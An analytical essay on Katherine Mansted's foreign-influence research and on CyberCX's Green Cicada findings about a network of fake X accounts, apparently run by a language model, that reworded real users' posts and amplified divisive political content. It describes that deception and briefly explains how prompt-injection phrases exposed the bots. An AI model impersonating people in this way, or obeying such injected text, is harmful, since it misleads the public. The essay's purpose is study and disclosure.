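Australia's Department of Home Affairs funded the research for Mansted's 2021 paper, though she alone was responsible for its views. Australia had made foreign interference a crime in 2018 and officially welcomed other foreign influence as long as it was open. She thought this division was too sharp and proposed a continuum of rising risk to Australia's values, interests and sovereignty, with unlawful interference at the far end. The domestic grey zone is the part of the continuum just before unlawful interference, where influence is lawful but harmful.

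She borrowed the idea from military strategists, who use "grey zone" for hostile acts short of war, and found the same four traits in both settings. The activity stays below the threshold for a legal response. It is deniable, because states work through proxies and online trolls. It is integrated, mixing lawful with unlawful methods and officials with private companies. It is also incremental, so a state broadcaster, for example, can build an audience with harmless material and then use it in a crisis. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese state channel CGTN repeated a report that protesters carrying toy weapons had an American-made grenade launcher. By the time a government recognises the pattern, it has to make the other state stop. That is harder than deterring it in the first place, because the other state must visibly back down.

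The domestic version also differs from the military one in three ways. Many of the people involved have political rights in Australia. Each country has to set its own limits, since these depend more on its laws and values than on international rules. Influence should be reciprocal, and it becomes riskier when one side can't respond. In 2019 the US National Basketball Association (NBA) apologised for a tweet supporting the Hong Kong protesters after the Chinese company Tencent cancelled streaming of some NBA games.

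Mansted drew four principles from this:

- **Active transparency:** officials should explain what a foreign link means and what people can do about it, as well as disclose it.
- **Attention to context:** criminal law should treat all countries alike, but people judging lawful influence should consider the source country's politics and aims.
- **Rights and social cohesion:** any stronger response should protect both.
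- **A decentralised response:** universities, companies, the media and citizens should do much of the work.

Her 2023 evidence to parliament left open whether she wanted a separate legal tier for authoritarian states. In the second principle, she wrote that no activity should count as risky merely because of the country it comes from, which suggests she did not want one.

Her main institutional proposal was an independent Sovereignty Commissioner, who would report each year on foreign influence by country and sector, run the transparency register and a national advice portal, and publish case studies. Home Affairs, which funded the research, already had a coordinator for countering foreign interference. Raising that official's profile would have been easier, but Mansted thought it would arguably be inappropriate because how much foreign influence a democracy accepts is more a political question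 than a security one.

She also wanted civil penalties for failing to register, because prosecutors would rarely use the criminal ones. She returned to privacy law, this time as a way to limit the data that foreign states could use to target Australians.

### What Australia took up

The parliamentary committee's 2024 report adopted Mansted's vocabulary more clearly than the institutions she had suggested, though its proposal to let officials register an organisation against its will resembles her idea of binding rulings. Mansted had wanted an independent office and civil penalties, but Sorial, Morris and Greste (2024), in *Foreign Interference and the Incremental Chilling of Free Speech*, still described a register under a departmental secretary, with prison terms for breaches. It would be harder to credit her with any change in privacy law or media funding, since a government could have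 other reasons for either.

### Free speech and the "Chinese influence" label

Sorial, Morris and Greste, two legal scholars and a journalist, want to scrap registration. They argue that it burdens political speech, duplicates information already public and imposes no reporting duty on social media platforms, where much interference happens. But the High Court upheld the scheme by five votes to two in a case brought by LibertyWorks, a conservative think tank, and the majority called the burden modest.

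Sorial and colleagues criticise the legislation rather than Mansted, and she shared some of their concerns. She had already complained in 2021 that people were reluctant to sign up because the register was seen as a blacklist. She wanted to repair the scheme and perhaps extend it. She suggested considering lower thresholds for the media and universities, whose work can have influence even when that isn't its purpose. Journalists and academics are among the people Sorial and colleagues most want to protect. Civil penalties would make the register less frightening, but they wouldn't resolve the objection that people must register before they can speak.

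In *The Weight of a Word*, Ross (2022) cites Mansted's paper in at least eight notes, but he also criticises the law. Mansted had described the interference offences as very narrow, but Ross argues that they go too far by punishing covert conduct that is neither coercive nor deceptive.

The political scientist Andrew Chubb examined the language of the debate in *The securitization of ‘Chinese influence’ in Australia* (2021). He traced how intelligence officials' fairly specific worry about espionage, political donations and pressure on dissidents grew after politicians and journalists took it up in 2017. The label "Chinese influence" came to cover a wide range of state and private activity, and it cast suspicion on people of Chinese descent. In a 2020 survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Chinese Australians said someone had threatened or attacked them over their background in the previous year.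 Chubb doesn't name Mansted, and most of the events he describes came before her paper, but a continuum that extends official concern to lawful conduct could broaden what is seen as a threat in much the same way.

Mansted objected to defining the problem as "Chinese" or "Russian" influence, and warned that the public might come to overestimate foreign influence, which could be as corrosive as ignoring it. She and Chubb both cite Yun Jiang, a former public servant, on the pressure Chinese Australians face from several sides. They disagree more about the press. Mansted credited the investigative journalism of 2017 with building support for the new laws, while Chubb thought reporting from that year had presented ordinary Chinese people as agents of infiltration.

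Her safeguards are mostly principles, with few procedures for applying them. One suggested task for the commissioner was to map the networks and organisations "commonly involved in influence activities", many of which would be lawful. The paper sets no test for including a group and gives groups no way to challenge their inclusion.

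## What has she reported and argued at CyberCX?

At CyberCX, Mansted led a team that did some of this mapping. In August 2024 the team reported a network of at least 5,000 inauthentic accounts on X (formerly Twitter), which it named the Green Cicada Network. It concluded that a language model almost certainly ran the accounts. They resembled the self-writing bots that Mansted had predicted in 2018, though CyberCX doubted that they could influence politics yet. CyberCX published the research under the team's name, so her own conclusions appear mainly in the press release and her remarks to journalists.

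### How errors exposed Green Cicada

CyberCX (2024) explained in its 14 August release that the team discovered the network in May 2024, when a cluster of accounts malfunctioned and all produced the same AI-generated response. Language models often give a stock reply when they refuse a request or can't make sense of it. An unsupervised program will post that reply, which someone running an account by hand would be very unlikely to do.

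Identical errors suggest a shared model but don't prove a shared operator, because two unconnected spammers could use the same chatbot. In *Green Cicada Network* (2024), its published summary of the research, CyberCX went further and judged that one system almost certainly controlled the accounts in concert. It concluded that the system was probably still experimental, based on patterns in the malformed posts and what it could infer about the system's design.

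The system reworded real people's posts and published them as new posts and replies. CyberCX called this laundering because the copied opinions appeared to come from new people. The accounts also engaged with real users' divisive posts to spread them further. Most of the material was about American politics, including voter ID rules and both criticism of and support for Kamala Harris. The accounts also posted about Australian debates over nuclear energy, immigration, relations with China and allegations of corruption in the CFMEU, a construction union, and about that summer's riots in Britain.

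Most of the accounts were dormant. Activity rose sharply in July 2024. The network also produced fewer errors over time, which removed some of the evidence that had exposed it. CyberCX expected a mature version to be extremely difficult for anyone except X to detect.

D'Souza (2024), a media researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, published a partial outside check, showing suspected Green Cicada accounts that prompt injection had exposed. Prompt injection means sending a model text that overrides its instructions. Here, phrases such as "I leave it to your discretion" produced a stock reply identifying the account as an AI. The accounts used traceable profile pictures from Russian websites rather than AI-generated ones.

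D'Souza's examples support the claim that language models ran accounts like these, but they can't confirm how many there were or who controlled them. His date for the network's first appearance, July 2024, is too late, because two of his own examples had existed since June 2023 and CyberCX had noticed the faulty cluster in May.

According to *5,000 Fake Accounts on X Controlled by AI Used in Disinformation Campaign* (Apostol, 2024), a news summary of the full research, X took only sporadic action and left many overtly linked accounts alone. CyberCX found that X had reversed Twitter's earlier efforts to detect, label and ban inauthentic accounts. Mansted said the case showed "gaps in X's willingness and ability to detect and respond to disinformation".

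### How strong is the link to China?

CyberCX graded its conclusions, as intelligence analysts usually do. Beyond its near certainty about the language model, it thought that:

- the system likely used a Chinese-language model
- its operators were plausibly preparing for the American presidential election in November 2024
- one person could possibly have developed it and run it on high-end consumer hardware

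It called the system "strongly associated" with China, a phrase that is harder to place on that scale. Apart from the model's language, the main evidence was a link to an AI researcher affiliated with Tsinghua University in Beijing and with Zhipu AI, a prominent Chinese AI company. CyberCX did not claim to have proved that the Chinese government ran the network.

The press release was less careful than the research. The analysts had found it "likely" that the network used a Chinese-language model, but the release stated as fact that such a model controlled it. Alastair MacGibbon, the company's chief strategy officer, called the network "a weapon", although the analysts had found it unlikely to be effective in its current state.

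The story changed again as others repeated it. HR Career's *Disinfo network exposed* mentions connections between Tsinghua University and Chinese military and intelligence services. A notice from CERT-EU, the cyber security service of the European Union's institutions, appears to attribute those connections to the AI company instead. CERT-EU was relaying CyberCX's findings, so its notice is not independent confirmation.

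Mansted thought the network fitted a wider change in China's methods. Chinese information operations had historically promoted the Communist Party's ideology, she said, but were starting to copy the Russian practice of amplifying divisive views from several sides. Posts for and against the same candidate match this practice.

However, CyberCX counted the divisive content as evidence of a Chinese origin because it was consistent with China's known methods, so it would be circular to count the same content as new evidence of those methods. Mansted described the change as broadly observed, so she evidently had other cases in mind, but Green Cicada adds little to them without a firmer connection to the Chinese state. If one researcher could have built the system on a powerful home computer, it may have been an experiment that no official ordered.

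That possibility does support her other conclusion, that generative AI makes large-scale deception available to many more people. CyberCX's suggestion about the election is harder to test. The company said it published mainly to expose the network before it caused harm, so if the accounts did little in November, that exposure might be why.

### A possible successor in 2026

About 18 months later, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026), of Clemson University in South Carolina, reported in *A New Brood* that they thought Green Cicada had returned. They described AI-assisted accounts on X that claimed to belong to people in Australia, the United States and the Philippines. Based on the coordination between the accounts and the structure of their posts, they thought it very likely that the network originated in China and used a language model.

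The Australian news site Crikey gave more detail in an article that a forum user, Deceptichum, copied out. The sample contained 27 supposedly Australian accounts, 62 American and 41 Filipino. The operators had stolen all 27 Australian accounts from real people, and several had posted quite different material before June 2025. The accounts mixed chat about local events with praise for Chinese culture and comparisons of daily life that favoured China over Australia. In November 2025, accounts from all three groups spread corruption allegations against the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, a frequent target of Chinese propaganda.

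The Clemson researchers linked the accounts to Green Cicada through similar phrasing, word counts, hashtags and network structure. They also found more leaked errors. One account asked for "the news event so I can write a relevant Twitter post", and a supposed American recommended a farmers' market with a picture bearing the watermark of China's state broadcaster. X's location feature showed that some accounts connected through an app labelled "China Android App", and eight accounts had information pointing directly to China.

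This is better evidence of a Chinese origin than of a common operator. Different people using the same model with similar instructions will get posts of similar length and wording. The location data covers only a small share of the 130 accounts, though it is harder to explain away than style. Like CyberCX, the researchers couldn't prove that the Chinese government was responsible.

Crikey also reported a leaked line from the 2024 network: "I must follow the guidelines and principles set by the Chinese government." Crikey treated such leaks as strong evidence that the operators had told the accounts to promote China. But Chinese companies must build models that obey state rules on content, so the line may have come from the model's training rather than from the operators. In that case, the line would help identify the model the network used, but not the network's purpose.

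The newer accounts only partly fit Mansted's view of China's methods. As she would have expected, some posted about inflammatory American subjects, such as immigration enforcement and the Epstein files. But much of their political content was the older kind of propaganda, which presents China favourably.

X suspended the network a day after Crikey's first article, according to ASPI's *X’s pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026). ASPI analyst Fergus Ryan called the Clemson research careful and credible but said the operation was small. By comparison, Google closed more than 10,000 YouTube channels linked to China in the last quarter of 2025.

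Later in 2026 X announced a much bigger takedown. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* describes suspected Chinese accounts that posted against American data centres, with cartoons of operators getting rich while consumers paid. According to TweakTown's figures, the accounts belonged to a bot farm of roughly 200,000, but only about 200 posted about data centres. X didn't say what the rest were posting or exactly how it had linked the accounts to China. The takedown shows that X is more able to act than Mansted saw in 2024, but outsiders still can't check its reasoning.

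AI companies can see the prompts used in these operations, which researchers studying X cannot. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their users wrote prompts in simplified Chinese asking for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, including some posts opposing data centres. This is direct evidence that people probably based in China use language models to impersonate Americans, though it doesn't confirm anything about Green Cicada.

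### How many people respond?

The Clemson accounts received little engagement (likes, replies and shares). The broadest figures come from *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the American national security contractor Two Six Technologies of pro-Russia and pro-China inauthentic accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Two Six trained machine learning models to find accounts that shared pro-Russia or pro-China content, did not admit to a government connection, and either posted automatically or misrepresented who ran them. On average, 86 per cent of the accounts the models flagged met these criteria, and the models found 83 per cent of the accounts that did.

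The typical account got one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. An average of 15 pro-Russia accounts each year did better, with tens of thousands of followers and 17 to 22 engagements per post. Many of those engagements came from real people, but some came from other inauthentic accounts. Two Six found no comparable group on the Chinese side.

Engagement is only a rough guide to influence, because people can believe a post without engaging with it, and a like doesn't show that anyone has changed their mind. Still, these figures are consistent with CyberCX's judgement that Green Cicada was unlikely to be effective, and they don't support MacGibbon's talk of a weapon.

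Two Six also found that the accounts halved their output between 2024 and 2026, so operators were not using AI to post more. The number of accounts active each year stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. They used more images, probably relied on AI for translation, and behaved more like humans. Pro-Russia accounts posted in a median of six languages, up from two in 2024, and more of them stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. These findings count against the argument that easily produced text favours volume, which Mansted had made in 2020 and which CyberCX repeated when it warned of malicious output at scale.

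The study can't settle the question because it excluded accounts that post only about another country's politics and never mention China, Russia or Ukraine, and many Green Cicada accounts may have been of that type. For the same reason, CyberCX's count of 5,000 accounts, most of them dormant, isn't comparable with Two Six's count of active ones.

### Ransomware, stolen data and AI attacks

Mansted's other main subject in her documented public work at CyberCX is crime. SecurityBrief Australia lists two stories from 2021 under her name. One covers cyber extortion, including ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. CyberCX (2021) saw such attacks on Australian and New Zealand organisations more than double between the first and second quarters of that year. The other story reported that many Australian local governments managed cyber risk badly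 and were vulnerable to ransomware and theft.

CyberCX later updated its guide to extortion, warning that attacks were still growing in frequency and impact, that every organisation was at risk, and that criminals were experimenting with "harm maximisation" tactics, according to Scoop.

Mansted also called on governments to urgently reform how victims of cyberattacks are informed, in CyberCX's *Cyber black market selling hacked ATO and MyGov logins*. The piece is about criminals who traded access to Australians' tax and government service accounts, and its headline described the breaches at the insurer Medibank and the telecoms company Optus as only the tip of the iceberg. This is among her more practical proposals, since people can't change a stolen password if they don't know it was stolen. It also continues her older argument that careless handling of personal data is a security problem.

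CyberCX has a commercial interest in such warnings. This affects the extortion figures more than the Green Cicada findings, although the Green Cicada summary also ends with a call for all organisations to update their threat models. Fake accounts post in public, so D'Souza could examine some of them and the Clemson researchers could compare a later network with the original. The extortion figures depend on what CyberCX itself observed, and its cases could rise partly because it has more clients.

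CyberCX's recent posts on AI in cyberattacks are by Mansted's colleagues, so they aren't evidence of her own views. Wilkinolls (2026) asked whether organisations were prepared in *Autonomous AI is accelerating cyber risk*, and Qu (2026) raised a similar question in *AI could change the economics of cyber attacks. Can defences keep up?* a few weeks later. Mansted's own public statements from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and the clearest example, the Future Women interview, is mostly about her career. She may well say more in private, since ANU National Security College says she regularly briefs government officials and business leaders.
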